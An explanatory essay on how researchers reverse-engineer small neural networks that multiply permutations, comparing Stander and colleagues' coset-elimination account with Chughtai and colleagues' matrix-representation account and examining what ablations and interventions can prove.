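# Dashiell Stander on standards of evidence for reverse-engineering neural network mechanisms

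## The network, the task and the standard of evidence proposed

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the computation its weights carry out. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and even a small network has too many for anyone to see at a glance what they do together. Researchers therefore look for circuits, parts of a network that carry out a particular computation, and try to describe them precisely enough for others to check.

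Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied small networks that had learned to multiply permutations, which means working out the result of applying one reordering of a few objects after another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, had already studied networks of the same design trained on the same task, and concluded that they multiply matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues described a different algorithm, in which the neurons rule out sets of wrong answers until one answer remains.

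The main lesson Dashiell Stander and colleagues draw is that a proposed mechanism for a network remains a theory until thorough tests have confirmed it, however neatly it fits the patterns in the weights. All four authors share this view. According to the paper's note on contributions, Stander, of the research group EleutherAI, wrote the training code and first found the circuit, and Stander and Qinan Yu ran the experiments that tested it. Honglu Fan worked on the circuit's formal properties, and Stella Biderman helped plan the core experiments.

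"The same network" here means the same design and training recipe, since each team trained its own copies. Stander and colleagues reproduced almost all of the earlier team's measurements, with the help of its released code, careful reporting and some personal correspondence, so the teams disagree mostly about what the measurements mean. Differences between the trained networks could otherwise have explained the dispute. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes, in its review of earlier work, a case where a change of training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for one task.

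### The research on grokking

The networks come from a line of work on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later becomes accurate on unseen ones. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in the blanks in tables of operations such as addition or division. Each element was an arbitrary symbol, so the data did not indicate that the symbols stood for numbers. In one run, on division modulo 97 with half the table used for training, accuracy on the training cells was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the remaining cells took nearly a million steps to reach that level.

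One of their original tasks was multiplication in S5, the group of all 120 orderings of five objects. When training used about 25–30% of the multiplication table, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median delay by 40–50%.

A year later Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network computes. Theirs added numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. It converts each number into a position on a circle, recorded as a sine and a cosine, and adds the two angles by a school identity:

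cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The network then gives each candidate answer c a score built from cos(w(a + b − c)), which peaks when c is the correct sum. It does this at five frequencies w, so the waves reinforce at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere. Sines and cosines like these are called Fourier components, and any pattern on a cycle can be split into them.

Nanda and colleagues offered four kinds of evidence. The weights and activations were periodic, the output weights matched the trigonometric formula, and most neurons (433 of 512) closely followed a single frequency. The fourth kind came from ablation, which means removing chosen parts and measuring the change in performance. As expected, removing any of the five frequencies seriously worsened performance, while removing everything else cut the network's error by 70%. They also found that the general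 mechanism formed well before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped, and that the jump came as the network lost what it had memorised. They acknowledged that the analysis had taken a great deal of manual effort and that their measures of progress were specific to small networks on one task.

Chughtai and colleagues, two of whom had worked on modular addition, extended the approach to other groups. Addition modulo 113 is the operation of one group, and positions on a circle are one way of writing that group's elements as matrices. The researchers proposed that networks use matrices in an analogous way for any finite group, and reported finding this in networks trained on seven groups, including S5 and S6 (the group of all 720 orderings of six objects). Their larger question was whether networks trained on similar tasks arrive at similar solutions, and they concluded that the general algorithm was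 always the same but the choice of matrices varied from run to run.

Stander and colleagues returned to S5 and S6 in December 2023 and published *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024) at the International Conference on Machine Learning. More recently, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric structure in a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images.

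This toy task is worth studying because a network that is perfectly accurate on pairs it never saw cannot be relying on a memorised list, so its weights must hold some general computation for researchers to find. The task is also small enough to test on every input. S5 gives 14,400 ordered pairs and S6 gives 518,400, and a few lines of code can compute the correct answer to each. Mathematicians understand the structure of these groups very well, which gives researchers candidate mechanisms to consider. But testing every pair cannot show how the network gets its answers, because any two correct algorithms would agree on all of them. Settling that question requires examining the network's internals.

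### Permutations, cosets and representations

A permutation, or ordering, of four objects can be written as a row, such as 4 3 2 1. The row is also an instruction for rearranging any four objects, and 4 3 2 1 reverses them. Multiplying two permutations means carrying out one instruction after the other, starting with the one on the right. Unlike in addition, the order matters. Swapping the first and third places of 1 2 3 4 gives 3 2 1 4, and reversing that gives 4 1 2 3. Reversing first and then swapping gives 2 3 4 1.

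The 24 orderings of four objects form the group S4. Six of them leave object 4 in the last place. These six form a subgroup, meaning that the product of any two of them is also one of the six, as is the inverse of each (the permutation that undoes it).

A coset is what results from multiplying every member of a subgroup, on one side, by the same fixed element. Let the fixed element be the swap of the first and last places. Multiplying on the left means doing the swap second, which carries object 4 from the last place to the first:

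4 2 3 1, 4 1 3 2, 4 2 1 3, 4 3 2 1, 4 1 2 3, 4 3 1 2

This left coset contains every ordering that begins with 4. Multiplying on the right means doing the swap first. The swap puts object 1 in the last place, which the subgroup's permutations don't change, so the right coset contains every ordering that ends with 1. Other fixed elements give the remaining cosets, for a total of four on each side. The left cosets sort all 24 orderings by the position of object 4, and the right cosets sort them by which object is last.

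Swapping the second and fourth places, applying a member of the subgroup that fixes object 4, and swapping back produces one of the six permutations that fix object 2. Subgroups related in this way are called conjugate. S4 has four such copies of S3, one for each object, and S5 has five copies of S4. Conjugate subgroups share cosets, which the later explanation relies on. For example, the set of orderings that begin with 4 is a left coset of the subgroup that fixes object 4 and a right coset of the subgroup that fixes object 1.

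Every permutation can be built from swaps of two objects, and it is even or odd according to how many swaps it takes. The parity is fixed but the number of swaps is not, since swapping a pair and swapping it back adds two swaps without changing the permutation. Stander and colleagues mistakenly write that the number itself is constant; Chughtai and colleagues state the rule correctly. The even permutations form a subgroup whose left and right cosets coincide, and its only two cosets are the even permutations and the odd ones. The parities of two permutations therefore determine the parity of their product. In S5 and S6, no other subgroup behaves so simply, apart from the trivial cases of the whole group and the identity alone. For the other subgroups, knowing which coset each input belongs to determines the coset of the product only for certain pairings.

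Researchers had seen cosets in these networks before anyone used them to explain how the networks work. When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network trained on S5, the permutations formed clusters, and each cluster was a coset of a ten-element subgroup or one of its conjugates. In similar plots, Chughtai and colleagues found that the input weights clustered by cosets of a twelve-element subgroup. They wrote that it was hard to tell whether the pattern meant anything, because the subgroups changed from run to run and the plotting method is partly random.

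Their own account rests on representations. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each group element a so that group multiplication becomes matrix multiplication, ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For permutations of three objects, the obvious choice is the 3 × 3 matrices that shuffle three coordinates. But shuffling doesn't change a vector whose three coordinates are equal, so this representation contains a smaller, trivial one. Removing the trivial one leaves a representation by 2 × 2 matrices. This is an irreducible representation, or irrep, because it contains no smaller representation. S5 has seven irreps, with matrices of size 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. Apart from the trivial one, the simplest is the sign, which is +1 for even permutations and −1 for odd. The standard representation, one of the two of size 4, comes from shuffling five coordinates and removing the trivial representation as before.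 Irreps play the role for a general group that frequencies play in modular addition.

The character of a representation at a given element is the trace of that element's matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. For the shuffling matrices, this is the number of objects left in place, and for the standard representation it is one less. In S5 the standard character is therefore 4 for the identity, 2 for a single swap and −1 for a permutation that moves everything. Characters are always largest at the identity, which makes them useful for picking out an answer. If c is the product ab, then abc⁻¹ is the identity and its character reaches the maximum.

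### The network and its training

The network receives two permutations, each as a list of zeros with a single 1 whose position identifies the permutation. Each input has its own embedding, a table that turns the permutation into a vector of numbers. The network joins the two vectors end to end and passes them to one layer of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum, the pre-activation, and the ReLU function sets negative values to zero. A final table, the unembedding, converts the neurons' outputs into a score for every permutation in the group, and the permutation with the highest score is the network's answer. The main network of Chughtai and colleagues had 256-dimensional embeddings and 128 neurons, for a total of about 142,000 weights for S5.

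The network applies no nonlinearity before the ReLU, so it is easier to analyse than its number of weights suggests. A neuron's pre-activation is always L(a) + R(b), where L(a) depends only on the left permutation and R(b) only on the right. On S5, 120 values of L, 120 values of R and 120 output weights describe a neuron completely. The two inputs are combined only through this addition and the ReLU's cut-off at zero. Any explanation has to show how these operations produce a multiplication table, and Stander and colleagues found the matrix account inadequate on this point.

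Both teams trained on 40% of all pairs, which is 5,760 for S5, and tested on the rest. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6. The December 2023 version lists hidden layers of between 128 and 4,096 neurons, with 250,000 passes through the training data for S5 and 200,000 for S6. The number of runs matters because Chughtai and colleagues had already shown that results from a single network don't reliably generalize to others. Their main S5 network used only two of the six nontrivial irreps, and they saw others only after training many more networks.

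### Five steps

For the December 2023 version Stander and colleagues went through twelve papers in mechanistic interpretability, including the two on modular addition and group composition, and drew out five steps that such work goes through:

1. Choose reference data that goes with the task.
2. Find the parts of the network whose activity is causally connected to that data.
3. Show that those parts account for a substantial share of the network's performance.
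4. Work out a model of what the parts compute.
5. Test causally that the model is faithful to the network, across different sets of data.

Twelve papers is a small sample, so the list is best read as a norm drawn from what the authors considered good practice. Its most useful feature is that it separates the third step from the fifth. Ablation belongs mainly to the third. If accuracy collapses when certain neurons are removed, those neurons matter, but we would expect the same collapse whether they were multiplying matrices or doing something else. The fifth step calls for causal interventions, which change something inside the network to test whether its behaviour changes as the proposed mechanism predicts. In a good intervention, rival mechanisms predict different results.

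Stander and colleagues argue that, by this standard, Chughtai and colleagues got as far as step four. The earlier team had a compelling theory that fitted the evidence and agreed with previous work, but no precise account of how one layer of neurons could multiply matrices, and without that it is hard to say what an intervention should do. Chughtai's team regarded their ablations as confirmation. Stander's team replied that the patterns both groups had found in the weights and outputs "did not uniquely determine a single circuit". They write that they became confident in their own explanation only after the interventions.

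They acknowledged that the standard is hard to meet. They described steps four and five as difficult, manual and largely ad hoc, and they knew of no case where anyone had applied their style of intervention to a real-world problem. They hoped for better tools, built on existing work that treats an explanation as a simplified causal model of the network. They also asked for a more exact shared vocabulary for circuits, because a reader or reviewer is even easier to mislead than the researcher who did the work. Finally, they asked for full reporting of training set-ups. Without it, nobody can tell whether two teams disagree because their networks differ or because one of the analyses is wrong.

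The fifth step includes testing across different sets of data, which adds little on this task. Such testing matters for a language model, which may behave differently on text unlike the sample under study. For S5, the 14,400 pairs are all the possible inputs, so the evidence must come almost entirely from the interventions.

The published version dropped the five-step list but kept the lesson. Its abstract applies the same vocabulary to the paper's own mechanism, describing how the researchers "confirmed our theory was a faithful description of the circuit's functionality".

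## From patterns in the weights to a proposed mechanism

The two teams saw much the same patterns in the weights, but Chughtai and colleagues seem to have had a candidate algorithm early on. They credit its core idea to Sam Marks, who was not a coauthor, and say a conversation with Marks and Joe Benton at a party started the project. They then measured how well each part of a trained network matched the algorithm. Stander and colleagues, by contrast, studied the weights for a long time before they had a mechanism to propose.

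### The representation account

The algorithm of Chughtai and colleagues, which they call group composition via representations, has three steps:

1. The embeddings convert the inputs a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The neurons multiply the matrices, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. The unembedding holds ρ(c⁻¹) for every candidate answer c, and gives c the score tr[ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)].

The score is the character of abc⁻¹, so it peaks when c is the product ab. With the standard irrep of S5, the right answer scores 4 and no other permutation scores more than 2. The sign irrep can't identify a single answer, because it gives the same score to all 60 permutations of the right parity. A network can use several irreps and add their scores. For modular addition, the matrices are 2 × 2 rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the mechanism Nanda and colleagues found is a special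 case.

The first step needs only a lookup table, and the trace in the third is just a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(ab). The second step is the hard one, because a neuron can only add L(a) to R(b) and cut the result off at zero. Chughtai and colleagues worked out how this could produce a multiplication for the sign irrep. If s and t are the signs of the two inputs, +1 or −1, then:

ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = 2st

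They found seven neurons in their main network that compute terms of this kind. (The paper prints the sum with plus signs only, which would always give the same number, but the output weights it describes supply the minus signs.)

For larger irreps, Chughtai and colleagues gave a similar formula, which multiplies two numbers when each is −1, 0 or 1, and wrote that they expected the network to do something similar. The formula uses four neurons for each multiplication, and multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, so the standard irrep would need 256 neurons. It is hard to see how that would fit in the main network, which had 128 neurons and used 119 of them for that irrep. They supposed that networks would use some more efficient method of multiplying matrices, but they didn't identify one in the weights.

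### Neurons that are constant on cosets

Stander and colleagues began with the group Fourier transform, which splits a function on a group into one part for each irrep. They found that individual neurons concentrated on single irreps. This agreed with the earlier team's results and resembled the pure waves in the modular-addition network, but they could not tell from it how the network multiplied group elements.

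After many dead ends, Stander and his coauthors noticed a neuron with a simpler pattern. Its values were nearly equal for permutations in the same coset of F20, a subgroup of S5 with 20 elements. With the five objects numbered 0 to 4, F20 consists of the permutations that send x to mx + k modulo 5, where m is not zero. Its cosets divide the 120 permutations of S5 into six sets of 20, so the neuron took about six distinct values where it could have taken 120. They found this "so strange and unexpected" that they had to look further.

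To find out how common the pattern was, they defined a concentration measure. Let f be a function that gives a number to each permutation, such as a neuron's L or R. For a subgroup H:

C_H(f) = (sum over the cosets gH of the variance of f within gH) ÷ (variance of f over the whole group)

The measure is zero when f is constant on every coset. S5 has only 156 subgroups, so a computer can try them all and find the one that gives each neuron its lowest score. Stander and colleagues take any score below 1 as a sign that cosets help explain the neuron. They report that the overwhelming majority of neurons concentrate heavily on cosets.

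The meaning of a score below 1 depends on the subgroup, because C_H sums the variances within cosets rather than averaging them. The whole group has only one coset, so its score is always 1. F20 has six cosets, so its scores can reach 6, and a score below 1 means that coset membership accounts for more than five-sixths of the neuron's variance. The subgroup of even permutations has two cosets, so a score below 1 means that coset membership accounts for more than half.

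Adding does have an advantage over averaging. A function that is constant on the cosets of a subgroup is also constant on the cosets of any smaller subgroup inside it, so the larger subgroup would never score better on an average. A sum counts the leftover noise once for every coset. Smaller subgroups have more cosets and generally score worse, so the search tends to pick the largest subgroup that fits.

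The exception is the trivial subgroup, which contains only the identity. Each of its cosets is a single permutation, with no variance, so C_H is zero for every function. A search for the lowest score over all subgroups would always return it. Stander and colleagues must have excluded it for the search to be informative, but they describe the search as covering every subgroup and do not mention an exclusion. This is probably just an omission in the write-up.

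### How one neuron rules out a coset

The paper's worked example uses two conjugate subgroups of S5: H1, which keeps object 1 in first place, and H5, which keeps object 5 in fifth place. They share a coset, the set of orderings that begin with 5. The neuron detects products that lie outside this coset.

In the product ab, b acts first and a then rearranges the result. If the row for a begins with 3, then a moves whatever is in third place to the front. So ab begins with 5 exactly when b has object 5 in third place. In general the neuron needs only two facts, the first entry of a and the position of 5 in b, and it can ignore everything else about the two permutations. The first entry of a identifies its right coset of H1, and the position of 5 in b identifies its left coset of H5. (H1 and H5 also share the set of orderings that end with 1, which is the coset that the paper's multiplication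 table describes. A neuron can test for it in the same way.)

L(a) takes one of five values according to the first entry of a. R(b) takes one of five values according to the position of 5 in b, and training has arranged these so that matching values cancel. Suppose, for illustration, that L is 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2 and that R is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The pre-activations are then:

| First entry of a | 5 is 1st in b | 5 is 2nd | 5 is 3rd | 5 is 4th | 5 is 5th |
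|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Of the 25 combinations, the five on the diagonal, where the product begins with 5, sum to zero. Of the other sums, ten are positive, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and ten are negative, which it turns into zeros. So when the neuron fires, the product cannot begin with 5, and the unembedding lowers the scores of all 24 orderings that do. An output of zero is less informative, because it occurs in 15 combinations and the product begins with 5 in only five of them.

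A second neuron with all the signs reversed removes the doubt, because it fires in the ten combinations where the first neuron's sum is negative. If neither fires, the product begins with 5. In real networks, Stander and colleagues report that one to fifteen neurons may work on the same coset, with a median of around four. A single neuron often fails to fire for a product outside its coset, but the neurons working on that coset rarely all fail on the same product.

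The same arrangement can test for any object in any place, which gives 25 cosets for S5. For each place in the product, the neurons for four of the objects fire and those for the fifth do not. The right answer is the only ordering that receives no penalty. F20 has six conjugate copies and therefore 36 shared cosets, and the elimination works the same way.

### Evidence that fits both accounts

Chughtai and colleagues had four kinds of evidence for matrix multiplication. The first came from the network's output scores, or logits. In their main S5 network, the logits had a correlation of 0.767 with the standard character of abc⁻¹ and 0.509 with the sign character. Together, the two characters accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and no other irrep contributed. They considered this a strong prediction, which anyone can check without looking inside the network.

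But a network that counts cosets would produce the same correlation. For each candidate c, it would count the places where c and ab hold the same object, which is the number of those 25 cosets that c and ab share. This count is also the number of objects that abc⁻¹ leaves in place, which equals the standard character plus one. If the product is 1 2 3 4 5 and the candidate is 2 1 3 4 5, they agree in three places and the character is 2. Subtracting one from the count therefore gives the character exactly, without any matrices. Stander and colleagues derive a more general version for families of conjugate subgroups whose cosets involve only one irrep besides the trivial one. The coset neurons in their networks don't count perfectly, since some penalties are larger than others, but the scores still follow the count.

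The second kind of evidence came from the embeddings. Chughtai and colleagues found that the embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, one for the sign irrep and 16 for the entries of the 4 × 4 standard matrices. They concluded that the embeddings were lookup tables for those matrices. However, the answers to the 25 questions about which object is in which place span the same 16 dimensions, plus a constant, so embeddings that stored only coset membership would pass the same test. Stander and colleagues looked for the matrices and found them only for the sign irrep.

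For the multiplication step, Chughtai and colleagues split up the variance of the standard neurons' outputs and found that 39.6% depended on ρ(a), 37.1% on ρ(b) and 11.3% on ρ(ab), with 12.1% left over. They took the ρ(ab) part as the result of the multiplication, and suspected that the remainder was a by-product of multiplying with a single ReLU. The variance of the illustrative coset neuron in the table above splits almost the same way. Over all 14,400 pairs of inputs, 38.8% depends on a alone, 38.8% on b alone and 11.8% on the product, which leaves 10.6%. The match is partly luck, because other choices of the five values would change the figures. Even so, a neuron that only compares cosets can produce the whole pattern, including the remainder.

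Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrices ρ(ab) from the neurons almost perfectly by a change of coordinates. This shows that the neurons contain the information in ρ(ab), but not how the network computed it. The entries of the standard matrices are weighted sums of the answers to those 25 questions, so any network that has computed the answers must also contain the matrices in this sense. Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the neurons multiply matrices, again except for the sign irrep, where the two accounts describe the same circuit.

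The remaining evidence, from ablations, cannot separate the accounts either, since both pick out largely the same neurons, those that concentrate on one irrep.

### Evidence said to separate the accounts

Apart from their interventions, Stander and colleagues rely most on coset concentration. The representation account doesn't predict it, because a function can be concentrated on an irrep without being concentrated on cosets. A function confined to the standard irrep can vary in 16 independent ways, while one that depends only on which object is in first place can vary in four. A network that multiplied matrices could use any coordinates for them, and in most coordinates the matrix entries would not be constant on cosets. Finding coset concentration in almost every neuron is therefore evidence for the coset account.

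They also point out that S5 has 156 subgroups but only seven irreps. Several subgroups can involve the same irrep, and most subgroups involve more than one, so circuits need not correspond one-to-one with irreps as the representation account supposes. This argument would be weak on its own. The 156 includes every conjugate copy of a subgroup, and there are only 19 subgroups up to conjugacy. More importantly, the number of subgroups available doesn't show how many a network uses.

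Stander and colleagues made a more direct comparison by correlating the output weights of different neurons. With rare exceptions, the correlation was about 100% for neurons working on the same coset, but it was only between 0 and 50% for neurons that work on different cosets but have related irreps. The neurons clearly form groups within each irrep, and the coset account explains what the groups are. This evidence is less decisive than the concentration on cosets, though, because a network that multiplied matrices might also assign several neurons to each matrix entry, and their output weights would agree too.

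The coset account less easily explains why individual neurons settle on a single irrep. Stander and colleagues attribute this to the concentration on cosets, and for some subgroups it does follow automatically. A function that is constant on the cosets of S4 can involve only the standard irrep, apart from a constant, and F20 likewise allows only one of the five-dimensional irreps. Other subgroups allow mixtures. For the twelve-element subgroup that shuffles three objects among themselves and the other two among themselves, the mixture is 55.6% the standard irrep and 44.4% a five-dimensional one. Under the coset account, a neuron could rule out cosets of that subgroup while using both irreps. The representation account explains the single-irrep pattern more easily because it treats each irrep as a separate circuit from the start.

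The reason may lie in training. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later proposed an explanation that draws on both accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They cite a result by Morwani and colleagues about networks that square their pre-activations, whereas the networks discussed here apply a ReLU. In networks that square, the solution that separates right answers from wrong ones by the widest margin must match what Chughtai and colleagues observed. The result doesn't directly carry over to ReLU networks, so it only suggests a possible explanation.

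## Testing the mechanism by removing and altering parts

The patterns in the weights favour the coset account mainly because neurons concentrate on cosets. Stander and colleagues therefore also experimented on the trained networks, first removing neurons and then changing how they worked.

### What removal can show

An ablation can show whether a group of neurons is necessary or sufficient for a model's accuracy, but not what the neurons compute. The group is necessary if accuracy collapses without it, and sufficient if accuracy holds when only that group remains.

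Both teams report their results as loss, the measure of error that training minimises. The loss is close to zero when the network assigns almost all the probability to the right answer. For S5, it is 4.79 when the network spreads its probability evenly over all 120 permutations.

When Chughtai and colleagues removed the component of the neurons' outputs that matched the standard matrices ρ(ab), the loss rose from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the components that depended on a alone or b alone made no difference. They then overwrote the relevant outputs with the exact entries of ρ(ab), and the loss fell by 70%.

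These tests are careful, but a network that eliminates cosets should also pass them. The matrix entries carry the same information as the network's answers to the 25 questions about which object is in which place, so deleting the entries or making them exact does the same to the answers.

The December 2023 version of the coset paper has a similar problem. Stander and colleagues selected the neurons that were more than 90% concentrated on a single irrep. Keeping only those neurons gave an accuracy of 98.2% over 107 runs on S5 and 100% over 24 runs on S6. Removing them cut accuracy to 8% on S5 and 4% on S6. The team concluded that the coset circuits were necessary and sufficient, but it had chosen the neurons by a property they should have under either account, and which the rival team had already reported. The drop in accuracy is also unsurprising, because every neuron that ever fired in the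 main network of Chughtai and colleagues belonged to some irrep, so removing all such neurons would leave none that fire.

In the published version, Stander and colleagues instead removed the neurons with a coset concentration score of 1 or more, which are the ones that cosets do not help to explain. Accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 S5 networks. This is better evidence, because accuracy would have dropped if neurons without coset structure had been doing essential work. However, the vast majority of neurons score below 1, so the test removes few neurons and does not show what the rest do with their coset information.

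### Causal abstraction

Stander and colleagues next drew on causal abstraction, a framework that Atticus Geiger and colleagues set out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). The researcher writes the proposed mechanism as a small high-level model with its own variables, such as "the product begins with 5", and states which parts of the network correspond to each variable. The high-level model must predict the network's behaviour on ordinary inputs and after changes to those parts. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines this precisely, requiring the high-level model and the network to agree for every input and every intervention on the matched parts.

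The standard test is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the value of an internal part with the value it takes on a second input, and checks whether the output changes as the high-level model predicts. The share of swaps on which the model and the network agree measures faithfulness. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, 100% agreement means the model exactly abstracts the network, and anything less means it is an approximation.

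*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the framework does not specify which interventions to evaluate, so researchers must choose them. A mechanism can therefore pass many tests that competing mechanisms would also have passed.

Stander and colleagues call their tests causal interchange interventions, but most of them flip signs, replace the ReLU or add noise, usually throughout the network, rather than swap in values from a second input. Each of these interventions tests a prediction of the coset account. However, none of them changes the answer to a single question such as "does the product begin with 5?"

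### The results

The S5 figures below are averages over 128 networks. The last column comes from Wu and colleagues, who repeated the tests on 128 runs of a network that adds modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group of integers modulo 53 has no subgroups except itself and the identity, so the coset account cannot be true of those networks.

| Change | Accuracy, S5 | Loss, S5 | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
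|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% |
| Swap left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% |
| Flip sign of left embedding | 0% | 22.39 | 0% |
| Flip sign of right embedding | 0% | 22.36 | 0% |
| Flip both signs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% |
| Noise centred at 0, spread 0.1 | 99.99% | 2.96 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.51% |
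| Noise centred at 0, spread 1 | 97.8% | 0.0017 | 76.90% |
| Noise centred at +1, spread 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% |
| Noise centred at −1, spread 1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% |

Every result on S5 matched what Stander and colleagues expected. Whether a result supports the coset account depends on what the representation account would have predicted. Except where a team is named, the comparisons below are inferences from the two published mechanisms, and neither team is responsible for them.

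Under the coset account, the left embedding stores membership in right cosets and the right embedding stores membership in left cosets, so swapping them should hurt accuracy. The swap reduced accuracy to 1%, close to the chance rate of 1 in 120. The rival account also predicts a failure, because matrix multiplication depends on order.

Almost any network would fail this test, because each half of the hidden layer has learned to use one embedding and the swap gives it the other. If the swap had only reversed the order of the inputs, a perfect network would have computed ba instead of ab, and would still have been right on the 5.8% of pairs for which the two are equal. The swap also ruined the networks trained on addition modulo 53, where order doesn't matter.

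In the coset account, the network relies on whether L(a) + R(b) is zero. Flipping both signs reverses the sign of every nonzero sum but leaves the zeros unchanged, so the network should still work. Flipping only one sign stops the matching values from cancelling, so the network should fail. Tests confirmed both predictions.

The representation account makes the same predictions more simply. Flipping both signs gives (−ρ(a))(−ρ(b)), which equals ρ(a)ρ(b). Flipping one gives −ρ(ab), which reverses the sign of every score and moves the right answer from first place to last. That would explain why accuracy was 0%, below chance, and why the loss was far worse than for guessing.

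The coset account can explain this too. For the illustrative neuron from the previous section and its mirror image combined, flipping L produces an average penalty of 2.4 when the product is in the coset and 1.4 when it isn't, which pushes the network away from the right answer. So the sign tests don't distinguish between the accounts.

### The absolute-value test

Stander and colleagues put particular weight on the test that replaces the ReLU with the absolute value. With a ReLU, a coset neuron misses about half of the products outside its coset. The absolute value would make it respond to all of them, so performance should improve. The loss fell by a factor of more than five million, though the text of the December 2023 version describes it only as lower than half the original.

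In the published version, they argue that the representation account does not predict this improvement. The claim does not hold up well against the formulas that Chughtai and colleagues gave. Any number x satisfies

ReLU(x) = (x + |x|) ÷ 2

so each neuron's output has a linear half and an absolute-value half. In the rival team's formula for multiplying two signs, the linear halves add up to

(s + t) + (−s − t) − (s − t) − (t − s) = 0

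Only the absolute values contribute to the result. Replacing every ReLU with an absolute value therefore doubles it:

|s + t| + |−s − t| − |s − t| − |t − s| = 4st

The original formula gave 2st. The formula suggested for larger irreps, which multiplies entries equal to −1, 0 or 1, doubles in the same way. If the network multiplied matrices like this, every product and every score would double, and so would the right answer's lead. The representation account, as originally sketched, therefore predicts the improvement.

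The size of the improvement also fits. When a network is nearly perfect and has one close runner-up, doubling the correct answer's lead squares the loss, and the square of 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ is 3.9 × 10⁻¹². With ten equally close runners-up, the new loss would be a tenth of that, 3.9 × 10⁻¹³, and the measured value was 3.69 × 10⁻¹³. Every permutation in S5 has ten others that differ from it by a single swap. Such a close match is probably partly coincidence, since the figures are averages over many inputs and networks, but it shows that doubling the lead is enough to explain a fall of this size.

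More generally, this test adds little because it was almost bound to succeed, whatever the mechanism, once the test with both signs flipped had succeeded. The absolute value of x is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so, apart from any constants added to the scores, the altered network gives each candidate the sum of its scores in the original network and in the network with both signs flipped. Those two networks were already almost perfectly accurate, and wherever both rank the right answer first, their sum does too, with a larger lead.

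Stander and colleagues could reply that the representation account never included a settled explanation of how the neurons multiply. Wu and colleagues likewise say that it leaves the ReLU step as a black box. Because of that gap, no firm prediction about changing the ReLU follows from the account. The claim is true in that sense, but the result then can't count as evidence against the account.

Wu and colleagues use the same decomposition of the ReLU to explain the improvement, although they apply it to their own description of the network, in which the linear halves also sum to zero. They also found the improvement in modular addition, where the loss fell from 0.0711 to 0.0045. The improvement is to be expected because the linear half is the sum of a term that depends on a and a term that depends on b. If only one input is known, every answer is equally likely, so neither term helps to identify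 the product, and there is little reason for a well-trained network to keep them.

### The noise tests

Stander and colleagues say that each coset neuron must have many pre-activations close to zero, because zero indicates that the product may be in the coset. To test this, they added random noise with different averages. Noise centred at +1 should make silent neurons fire and penalise the right answer, while noise centred at −1 should mostly leave them silent. Accuracy was 88% with noise centred at +1 and 98% with noise centred at −1, which they took as a sign that the circuit uses zero as its threshold.

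The difference may have a simpler cause, assuming the noise enters before the ReLU. A coset neuron and its mirror image have pre-activations d and −d. Without noise, their combined output is 0 when the product is in the coset and |d| when it isn't. For the whole-number values in the illustration, raising both pre-activations by 1 changes these outputs to 2 and |d| + 1, while lowering both by 1 changes them to 0 and |d| − 1. Either way, the gap between the two cases shrinks from |d| to |d| − 1, so a constant shift does equal harm in both directions.

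The difference is in the random part of the noise. An upward shift lifts more neurons above zero, where the ReLU passes their noise on, and a downward shift pushes more of them below zero, where the ReLU outputs zero. This would happen in most ReLU networks whose pre-activations are spread evenly around zero. It would also explain why, in both sets of networks, noise centred at −1 reduced accuracy slightly less than noise centred at 0.

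In the December 2023 version, Stander and colleagues also describe replacing the activations of firing neurons with random values around each neuron's mean, a test that might have been more informative. The results table has no row named for this test, though the rows for noise centred at 0 may report it. If a coset neuron works as a switch, it should matter whether it fires but not how strongly. Matrix multiplication with finely graded entries would need the exact strengths, so this test could have distinguished the two accounts. The formula for entries of −1, 0 and 1 would still be hard to exclude, because its neurons only output 0 or 1.

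### What the tests are worth

Wu and colleagues conclude that the interventions give no evidence against the coset account and no strong evidence for it. They think such interventions may be strong evidence against an explanation when they fail, but are weaker evidence for it when they succeed. They add that interventions don't measure how much an explanation simplifies the network, and propose compact proofs as a complement.

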